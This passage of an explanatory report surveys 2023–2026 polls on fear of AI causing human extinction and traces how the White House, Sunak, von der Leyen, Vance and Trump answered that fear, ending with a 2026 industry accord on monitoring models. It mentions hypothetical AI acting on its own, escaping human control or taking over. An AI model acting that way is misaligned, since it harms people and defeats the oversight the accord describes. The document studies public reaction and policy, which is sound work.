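| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico/Public First (The Blaze) | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
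| 16–18 September 2026 | CBS/YouGov (CBS News) | 2,051 US adults | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most worried |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| 30 September–5 October 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos (CNA) | 3,526 US registered voters | Whether AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | 62% yes |
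| October 2026 | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | US adults | How high the risk is of human extinction from AI's growth | 33% high |

### Whether the fear grew

When Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI endangering humankind in August 2025, it found roughly the same share as the 62 per cent of October 2026. The attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings came between the two polls but, oddly, neither seems to have changed people's answers.

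The question may be too blunt to pick up the change. It is about what AI *could* do, and a majority already agreed in 2025. Someone who agreed then and gave it little further thought counts the same as someone who now worries about it often. The result changes only when people switch between yes and no, and those who still said no in 2025 may have been the hardest to persuade.

If that is right, a question that measures strength of feeling should show a rise. The share who are "very concerned" was 19 per cent in YouGov's poll of April 2023 and 38 per cent in Quinnipiac's of September 2026. This is only weak evidence of a rise, because YouGov asked about the end of the human race and Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, which is easier to believe in.

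YouGov's repeated question is better evidence because its wording stayed the same. YouGov found 46 per cent concerned in April 2023 and 43 per cent that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36 per cent were concerned about the same possibility in a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024. YouGov again found 43 per cent in June 2025. Concern had therefore fallen and risen again before Coxon became known.

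YouGov asked again in September 2026. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern had risen since 2023 from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent. The 19-point rise is too large to be chance, because even if each poll included only 200 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be about 10 points. If liberals are about three in ten American adults, their shift alone would add 5 or 6 points to the national figure.

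That seems to contradict Reuters/Ipsos, but YouGov's comparison starts in 2023, so some of the rise may have come before August 2025. A YouGov poll from early 2026 suggests that much of it came later. In that poll, 46 per cent of Democrats were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, close to the 2023 figure for liberals. However, Democrats and liberals are different groups, and "a technology" may sound less alarming than AI.

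Other repeated questions also give mixed results. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March 2026. Reuters/Ipsos found that 57 per cent of voters opposed using AI to choose the target of a military strike, up from 49 per cent in August 2025. Opinion in the Reuters/Ipsos polls has therefore shifted on this question, but not on whether AI could endanger humankind.

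Some unease about AI was growing well before September. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026), published in August, reports Pew Research Center findings that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026. The main fear was about jobs. Seventy-one per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

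### A rise that could be chance

Reuters/Ipsos also asks whether AI is having a negative effect on society. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent said yes, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest share since the pollster began asking in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The three-point rise may be due to chance rather than Coxon's warning, because two samples from an unchanged public will usually differ a little.

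The September poll had 1,277 respondents. Suppose that August's had the same number. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much chance alone makes it vary, is then

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points.

Multiplying the unrounded standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 3.8 points. If opinion had not changed, the two polls would still differ by less than 3.8 points about 95 times in 100, and by three points or more about 12 times in 100. A three-point rise is therefore well within what chance could produce.

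The Straits Times doesn't give the size of the August sample, but the omission hardly affects the conclusion. About 4,800 people would have had to answer in August for a three-point rise to be statistically significant by the usual test, and even the unusually large Reuters/Ipsos poll of October had only 4,506 respondents. Rounding adds some doubt in both directions, since the unrounded gap between 36% and 39% could be anywhere from two to four points.

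Opinion may still have changed. A real rise of three points would look just like this, and a single pair of polls of this size would often fail to detect it. If the share had risen slightly every month since March, the full series would be much better evidence of a rise than the latest change alone.

### Whether people had it on their minds

The other possibility is that about as many people believed the claim as before, but more of them were thinking about it. The Argument's poll is a good baseline for this. It found that 27 per cent of voters thought extinction by AI likely but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues, so most of those who thought extinction likely did not put AI in their top two.

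Voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue. Of all voters, 27 per cent thought extinction likely and 25 per cent thought so without ranking AI in their top two issues, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Only about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely therefore ranked AI. Another 4 per cent of all voters ranked AI without thinking extinction likely, which is between 5 and 6 per cent of the remaining 73 per cent of the electorate. These shares are rough because of rounding.

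The headline of Jain's article, which says that these voters "don't care", is too strong. A person who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care and still care about a third. Jain himself argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they notice its effects in their own lives.

None of the autumn polls in the table repeated the question about top issues, so they can't be used to tell whether the 6 per cent grew. The closest evidence is from the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, which found that 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. But people can follow a story briefly without considering it a priority, and there is no earlier figure to compare with the 69 per cent.

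By October Reuters was describing AI as a significant issue in the campaign for the November midterm elections. That would be a change from June, but much of the interest was in data centres and jobs. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60 per cent said the same of illegal immigration. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Voters could therefore have come to see AI as their most important issue that autumn without thinking about extinction.

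Interviews accompanying another October poll show that one person can hold both fears. The poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the "Terminator" film and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI was going.

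The evidence therefore supports only half of the idea that people thought about the danger more while their level of concern stayed flat. Concern stayed flat on the Reuters/Ipsos question, though not among YouGov's liberal respondents. It is still unknown whether people thought about the danger more, and The Argument could answer much of this by asking people again about their top two issues. These polls also stop in October, so they can't show whether the worry lasted until family conversations at Thanksgiving.

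### Other countries

Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Between 55 and 65 per cent in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to a Ukrainian report, IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The American figure was 63 per cent.

Americans stand out more in the most extreme answer. In the United States 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, against an average of 12 per cent across all six countries, which puts the average for the other five at about 11 per cent. Americans and Europeans may read the same warnings differently, or Americans may just have seen more of them that week. The countries differed less over what to do, with between 45 and 51 per cent in each wanting to pause the development of more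 powerful AI.

YouGov has asked people in Britain since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5 per cent chose robots or AI. The share rose by 10 points in 2023, which YouGov connected with ChatGPT and with the one-sentence statement on extinction that AI executives had signed. A burst of warnings can therefore coincide with a sudden change in belief, at least when few people held the belief before.

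British answers depend on the question as much as American ones do. In a December poll taken before the surge, YouGov found that 75 per cent of 1,287 adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but only 9 per cent had mentioned AI unprompted in a Rethink Priorities survey. AI was also far from the top when the Office for National Statistics asked people in June 2026 about important issues facing the country. The cost of living was named by 88 per cent, the health service by 78 per cent and the economy by 70 per cent (ONS, 2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September, so British concern seems to have risen along with the news.

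Rethink Priorities also cites an earlier survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, which asked Americans and Dutch people to name three possible causes of extinction by 2100. About 7 per cent of the Americans and 11 per cent of the Dutch mentioned AI. If these small figures are a fair guide, Americans were not initially the most worried nation.

### Age, sex and party

Young people worry more about AI than older people do. In April 2023, 60 per cent of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. YouGov found an age gap about as large for climate change and asteroids, but none for nuclear weapons. In October 2026 the Associated Press and NORC found that people under 30 were still more concerned than those over 60 about the speed of AI development. The ABC poll found that 65 per cent of people under 30 thought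 AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over.

Concern about extinction was higher among people who used AI or said they knew a great deal about it. In 2023, 63 per cent of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, against 37 per cent of those who never used them. In the survey from the end of 2024, concern was 36 per cent overall but 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Age probably explains some of this again, if young people use AI more. But the results count against the idea that the fear will fade as people get used to the technology.

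Differences between men and women are smaller and less consistent. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found women more doubtful than men that AI would ever become smarter than people, yet more in favour of pausing its development, which men were about one and a half times as likely to oppose. In Britain in 2024, men seemed slightly more likely than women to name AI as a cause of extinction, but the difference could easily have been chance. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and behaviour, found women slightly more worried about AI in an American study from October 2025. All the demographic traits it examined together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in concern, so sex and age are a poor guide to how worried someone is.

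The same study found no significant effect of political alignment. In 2023 the small difference was in the opposite direction, with Rethink Priorities estimating that 6 per cent of Republicans and 3 per cent of Democrats thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. This was partly because so many Democrats chose climate change instead.

By autumn 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats thought the risks of AI very serious, against 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Around three-quarters of Democrats told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

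The gap looks smaller in Politico's poll, where 70 per cent of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. In each group, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The main difference was that more Harris voters called the risk "significant". A CBS poll from the same week found that views did not closely follow party or age. It asked about AI harming people rather than ending humanity, which may have divided respondents less.

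YouGov's figures suggest that the partisan gap widened because the left became more worried, since conservatives were about as concerned in September 2026 as in 2023. Trump had by then publicly dismissed the danger. He may have kept conservatives' concern from rising with everyone else's, but he did not noticeably reduce it.

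## How governments answered the fear from 2023 to 2025

Officials had been answering questions about extinction for more than three years when President Trump dismissed the danger in September 2026. On 30 March 2023, the day after the pause letter became news, a reporter at the White House asked one of the early questions, quoting a warning that everyone on Earth would die.

Officials can answer a fear in three ways. They can *dismiss* it as baseless, offer *reassurance* that somebody is dealing with the danger, or *acknowledge* that the fear is reasonable. Acknowledgement and reassurance often come together, because a government that says it is handling a danger implies that the danger exists. Dismissal is harder to combine with the others, because a government that calls a danger imaginary will struggle to justify paying people to study it.

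Governments gave many of their answers at *staged appearances*, public events arranged at least partly so that people would see them and journalists would report them. The historian Daniel Boorstin described such events in *The Image* (1962) and called them "pseudo-events". In his example, the owners of a hotel want more prestige. Instead of hiring a better chef or mending the plumbing, they take a public relations consultant's advice and hold a banquet for the hotel's thirtieth anniversary, with prominent citizens on the committee, and the newspapers report it. Somebody plans a pseudo-event mainly to get it reported, and its relation to the facts is unclear, since the hotel is no better than before. The event also tends to make its message true, because a hotel becomes more distinguished when newspapers report that prominent people celebrated it.

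The organisers of a staged event choose its subject, guests and timing, so it helps to know who they were and what came of their promises. A speaker at such an event may still be sincere, and the event can have real results.

### Washington in the spring of 2023

On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. She pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the previous October. Without naming Eliezer Yudkowsky, Doocy then brought up his warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" unless there was an indefinite pause, and asked whether she would agree that this "does not sound good".

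The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), shows the room laughing first, at Doocy's understatement. Jean-Pierre then joined in and commented on his delivery, though people have since described her as laughing at the idea of extinction. Doocy tried again, asking, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She replied that there was a "comprehensive process", a phrase she used five times in the exchange, and said the administration was taking the matter "very seriously". Then she thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", an American journalist whom Russia had detained.

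Jean-Pierre offered reassurance, but many viewers probably took the exchange as a dismissal. The Independent's headline began *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023). The reassurance was also weak, because the Blueprint, as she described it, was about safety, civil rights and civil liberties, and the administration had published it before ChatGPT came out.

The White House had not chosen to discuss AI that day, but it did choose to five weeks later, on 4 May 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. President Biden "dropped by" to tell them that their products must be safe before release, according to the official summary (White House, 2023). Officials had told journalists beforehand to expect a "frank conversation", Deseret News reported, and the summary also called the discussion frank. Boorstin would have recognised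 the technique of describing an event before it happens.

The White House listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but did not list extinction. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) similarly warned of threats to security, civil rights and faith in democracy. Less than four weeks later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

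According to PYMNTS's *White House Says Companies Must Ensure AI Systems Are Safe*, the Biden administration promised $140 million for AI research and said leading developers would submit their systems to a public evaluation. It announced both before the meeting began, so neither resulted from it. More substantial steps followed later in the year. Seven large technology companies agreed to voluntary rules, and on 30 October Biden signed an executive order on AI.

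### Two leaders quote the extinction statement

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was less guarded than the White House. In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, she read out the whole extinction statement as an example of "very real threats" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

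Von der Leyen clearly acknowledged the fear. She then went straight on to what Europe should do, under the headings of guardrails, governance and innovation, without saying how likely extinction was or telling her listeners to stay calm. The guardrails were the AI Act, a law that Parliament was already negotiating with the member states. She had promised AI legislation in her 2019 programme, so the law was not a response to the extinction statement, though she presented it as part of one. For governance, she wanted an international panel of experts like the IPCC, the panel on climate change. Under innovation, a few minutes after warning of extinction, she offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train their own models.

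Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence six weeks later, on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society in London. His government had arranged the speech to prepare for its AI summit the following week, and on the same day it published its analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) discussed weapons and fraud before turning to the "most unlikely but extreme" case, in which humanity completely loses control of a superintelligence. He told people that this was not something to "be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen.

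Sunak argued that although the danger was uncertain and unlikely, leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many developers were warning of it. He promised "peace of mind" three times, in effect proposing that the government worry about the danger so that citizens need not. That is reasonable, in the same way that a homeowner can buy fire insurance and then worry less about fire.

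But it works only if people trust the government to control the danger, and parts of the speech gave them reasons for doubt. Sunak said that even the companies did not always fully understand what their models could become capable of. He argued against rushing to regulate because Britain should encourage innovation, and because he did not see how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Instead of a law, he announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models, because companies should not be "marking their own homework". The institute would depend on access that the companies had granted voluntarily, so without a law they could presumably take it back.

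Journalists reported this speech very differently. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) opened with the risk of extinction and attributed the experts' sentence to Sunak. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* began with his advice not to lose sleep. In the Spectator, Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggested the nickname "Dr Doom". Readers may have thought the prime minister had raised the alarm or calmed it, depending on the outlet.

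Some experts cited by Computer Weekly thought that, despite his reassurance, Sunak was still too concerned with speculative catastrophes and not concerned enough with the harm AI was already doing. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), doubted that looking far ahead would achieve much. He said extrapolation is so inexact that its results are often no better than random.

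### The Bletchley Park summit

The British government convened the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. The government's decision to invite China was controversial, and Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" by it.

On the first day of the summit, the governments present agreed on a declaration. UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities". Later, the signatories warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* quotes this passage and counts 28 signatories, including the United States, China and the European Union. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*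 gave the text "maybe B+", and noted that it covered deliberate misuse and problems of control but did not mention an AI takeover or the death of everyone.

The signatories had therefore accepted both ways AI could cause disaster without naming extinction as a possible outcome. This may be why so many could sign. "Catastrophic harm" can mean the failure of a power grid or the end of humanity, and rival governments did not have to agree on which they meant.

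The next day Britain, as chair, called the declaration "a landmark agreement" in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK Government, 2023). Sunak also repeated his promise in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), saying the summit would help the world seize AI's opportunities while giving people "the peace of mind that we will keep them safe".

On the summit's first day, Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London and went much further than the White House had in May. She said AI could enable vast cyberattacks and "AI-formulated bioweapons", and that people called these threats existential because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity", as quoted in Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023). Her examples concerned people using AI for attacks rather than losing control of it. She also wanted "AI safety"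 to cover the "full spectrum" of threats, including bias and disinformation, so she acknowledged both the fear of extinction and the complaint that it got too much attention.

Harris's speech only briefly mentioned the summit, which she was to attend the next day. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) listed American measures to accompany the speech. British officials denied that they minded. One told Reuters, in a report carried by RNZ (2023), that the American "policy blitz" was not necessarily a bad thing, but "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

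The summit still had lasting results. Britain set up the institute, and the government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio had agreed to lead a "State of the Science" report on the risks of frontier AI. That report grew into the International AI Safety Report, which journalists were still citing in September 2026. A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024.

### Sunak interviews Musk

A few hours after the summit closed, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage at Lancaster House in London. The interview came closer than any other event of 2023 to Boorstin's pseudo-event. Sunak hosted it for more than 300 business leaders, according to *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will reach 'a point'* (Villegas, 2023). Nobody broadcast it live and no independent crew filmed it, according to The Irish News' *AI will mean no work if not wanted* (2023). The public could watch it afterwards on X, which Musk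 owned.

*Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (Henshall, 2023) reports that Musk posted a cartoon mocking leaders who claimed to take AI risk seriously, earlier on the day he appeared on stage with Sunak. On stage he thanked Sunak for the summit, which he predicted would "go down in history as being very important". He said he had been "somewhat of a Cassandra", the prophetess nobody believed, and wondered what would happen if a humanoid robot received a software update and was "not so friendly any more". Sunak replied that "we've all watched" films in which someone eventually switches the robot off.

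In the video on Dailymotion, Sunak called the danger "a potential risk", "not a definite risk", and said his job was to protect the country by testing models before their release. He said he was delighted that this testing had been agreed that day. He then asked Musk what governments should do. Musk said that Silicon Valley would find regulation annoying but that "having a referee is a good thing".

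A week earlier Sunak had said that companies should not mark their own homework. Musk had founded an AI company, xAI, that July, so Sunak was now asking an AI developer how governments should oversee the industry. Some commentators complained that Sunak was flattering a man who had let misinformation spread on X.

Sunak's conversation with Musk produced no new promise about extinction, and the headlines focused instead on Musk's forecast that "no job is needed". Sunak was visibly uncomfortable with the forecast and said that work gives people meaning. The Institute for Government judged the summit a brief success for Sunak that voters were unlikely to notice much. Its commentator thought Sunak's effort suggested he was thinking about his legacy, and mentioned speculation that he might one day work in Silicon Valley.

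### Paris, February 2025

Emmanuel Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They called it the AI Action Summit, whereas Bletchley had been the AI Safety Summit. More than 1,000 people attended, and the main themes were innovation, investment, the environment and access for all, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). The French organisers hoped to attract money to Europe's AI companies. Macron promoted France's nuclear power with the phrase "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's oil-drilling slogan "drill, baby, drill", as reported in Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

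The American vice president, JD Vance, began his speech by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). His four main points were that American AI should remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs. None of them dealt with extinction, though he did answer the fear of unemployment by promising that AI would "never replace human beings". He was also scornful of caution, saying in a passage quoted by The Journal that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but "by building".

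Vance's main points don't exactly fit any of the three answers. To dismiss a fear, an official has to mention it and call it baseless, but Vance mostly treated safety as a distraction from his real subject. Changing the subject may affect a worried listener in much the same way as dismissal, but it is safer for a leader because it makes no claim that later events could disprove.

The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. Britain, which had hosted the earlier summit at Bletchley, did not sign either. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, though the institute kept testing models.

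### Why leaders turned to competition and growth

Vance preferred growth partly because he thought restricting AI now would paralyse a promising technology and "unfairly benefit incumbents", since large companies can afford to comply with rules that might ruin a start-up. He also wanted the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips. His examples of bad regulation were European laws on online content and privacy, which he said burdened American firms. These laws may well be expensive for small companies, but they were not written to prevent an AI catastrophe, so their cost is weak evidence about whether rules meant to prevent one are worth having.

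The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology until they know it is safe. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) worried that the rift between governments over AI could have disastrous consequences. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

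This was partly because different people were in office. Sunak had lost power in July 2024, and Trump had replaced Biden three weeks before the summit and revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. But that does not explain von der Leyen, who had quoted the extinction statement in 2023 and was still president of the Commission. In Paris she announced a plan to raise 200 billion euros for investment in AI.

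Her emphasis changed less than it seems, because growth had been part of the official answer from the start. In 2023 she and Sunak had both followed their warnings with offers of computing power, and Sunak had argued that safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment. At Bletchley they could promise both safety and growth because they had not yet had to give up much of either. By 2025 they saw a sharper choice between the two. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model, and governments that slowed their own companies risked falling behind. There had been no AI disaster since 2023 to make slowing down look safer.

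The critics who had accused Sunak of dwelling on speculative catastrophes now heard leaders talk less about extinction, but Vance did not replace it with the concern about bias or surveillance that they also wanted. He favored fewer rules of every kind, including some that protect people from harms they already face.

Polls from the period give little evidence of how the public reacted to these events. The share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race was slightly lower four months after the Paris summit than just after the White House briefing. But that question measures fear of AI, not reactions to any leader, and most Americans had probably paid little attention to the summits in Buckinghamshire and Paris.

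## How the Trump administration answered from September 2026

Vice President JD Vance could choose his subject at the Paris summit in 2025, and he mostly left out the danger from AI. On Thursday 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI wiping out humanity. "No, I don't have any," he said.

Over the next three months Trump called the fear a hoax, while his administration signed a safety agreement with six companies and set up a task force to study the risks. He never accepted the extinction claim, and the oversight he and his officials arranged was voluntary.

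### From a golf course to Truth Social

On Sunday 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump was watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. According to Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026), he replied that "we could put guardrails", but that "very negative forces", which he did not identify, were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also argued, as he would for months, that the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI wins".

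Later that day a reporter asked Trump whether he was trying to minimise the risks. "I'm not downplaying," he said, adding that AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). On Sunday he rejected the idea of a catastrophe but allowed that AI might do some harm and that some rules might be useful.

Trump was much less accommodating on Monday. In a Truth Social post reproduced in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, but didn't name any laws. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that only China was happy about it.

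The post groups people who fear extinction with people who oppose data centres. But the best-known people calling for caution that weekend were Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies depend on data centres and would gain nothing from a conspiracy against them.

### The call to Jensen Huang

The same morning, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was giving an interview on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and they talked for about five minutes.

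Trump told Jensen Huang by phone that "the robots will not be taking over" and "the whole thing is a hoax", according to *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). He added that opposition to AI helped people who did not want America to succeed, who might be "political people" or the Chinese. Huang assured him that "we're not going to let that happen", and the crowd applauded.

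The summit was a friendly setting, hosted by the technology investors who present the All-In podcast. One of them, David Sacks, had been Trump's "AI czar", the official who coordinates AI policy, and still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Huang's company, Nvidia, is a major supplier of chips for advanced AI, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Trump was still backing data centres ahead of the November elections, while many candidates from both parties were avoiding any link to them. These interests make the applause at the summit a poor guide to public opinion, though they don't make anyone's argument wrong.

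Huang was more careful than Trump when he discussed the warnings separately. He called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science". But he also praised Coxon's "great courage" and thought companies should slow down or stop for a while if they believed they were losing control (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Huang evidently thought that Coxon was sincere and that other people's predictions were bad science, which is hard to reconcile with a hoax, since a hoax requires somebody to be lying.

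Trump also said on the call that "we have to be careful". Scribner's article omits that remark and quotes three sentences from Trump, 25 words in total. The headlines of Stanciuc's article and Compton's *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit* (2026), for Fox Business, both use the word "hoax". Three weeks later, CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) still used it to sum up his view. Reporters had good reason to prefer the word, since a president calling the fear a hoax is more newsworthy than one asking for care. But people who read only the headlines saw a firmer dismissal than the audience in Los Angeles heard.

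Scribner and Compton both describe the call as a surprise, and no evidence seems to have emerged that anyone arranged it. There is some reason to suspect that someone did, since a presidential adviser was among the summit's hosts, Huang had his phone switched on during an interview, and Trump's opening joke shows that he knew he was on speaker. These details also fit an unplanned call, because people forget to silence their phones and Huang may have told Trump about the audience. The call may also have surprised Huang but not the hosts. Messages between the White House and the organisers would settle the question.

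Even if nobody planned the call, Huang turned a private conversation into a staged appearance by putting it on speaker in front of a sympathetic audience while several people filmed. He could have let the phone ring or called back later.

### A new name for AI

Trump kept dismissing the fear the following week. On 21 September he mocked people who had predicted "We'll all be dead" and insisted that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). The next day he told the United Nations that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", and he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. He also rejected "globalist" control of it, in the words of Clark (2026), in *Trump*, an article for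 the conservative site RedState. (He nevertheless discussed AI with China's president that same week.)

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order that made the new name official. Under the order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law allows, and "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. According to the newspaper, the change was meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. Trump told reporters that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news" (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*), apparently because he disliked the suggestion that the intelligence isn't real.

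"Superintelligence" was an odd choice of name for calming people, because researchers already use it for the far more capable machine that Coxon and Evan Hubinger fear. Trump's order applies the name to everything that American law already defined as AI, presumably including software that recommends films. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.

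The new name therefore blurs the distinction between present and future models, which matters a great deal to the extinction claim. An official who now says super intelligence is safe may mean today's chatbots, while a frightened listener may think he means a future machine that could kill everyone.

Trump kept defending the name for months. On 28 November he criticised the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence", and claimed that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would "soon be making that term mandatory". He did not explain who would have to use it, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. The former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger replied that he would "immediately disregard" anything said by anyone who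 used the phrase. Billy Binion, a reporter for the magazine Reason, thought Trump was policing language just as conservatives accuse progressives of doing.

### What the six companies promised

Hours before he signed the order, Trump had lunch at the White House with nearly two dozen technology leaders to discuss the risks of AI. At the end of the lunch, he and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

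The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised to set up. The promises had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some dates when they met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A Brazilian report, TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), adds that they promised a timetable for their technical controls.

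| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking | Timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | To have an independent body assess the controls | 31 December 2026 |
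| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the other layers | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

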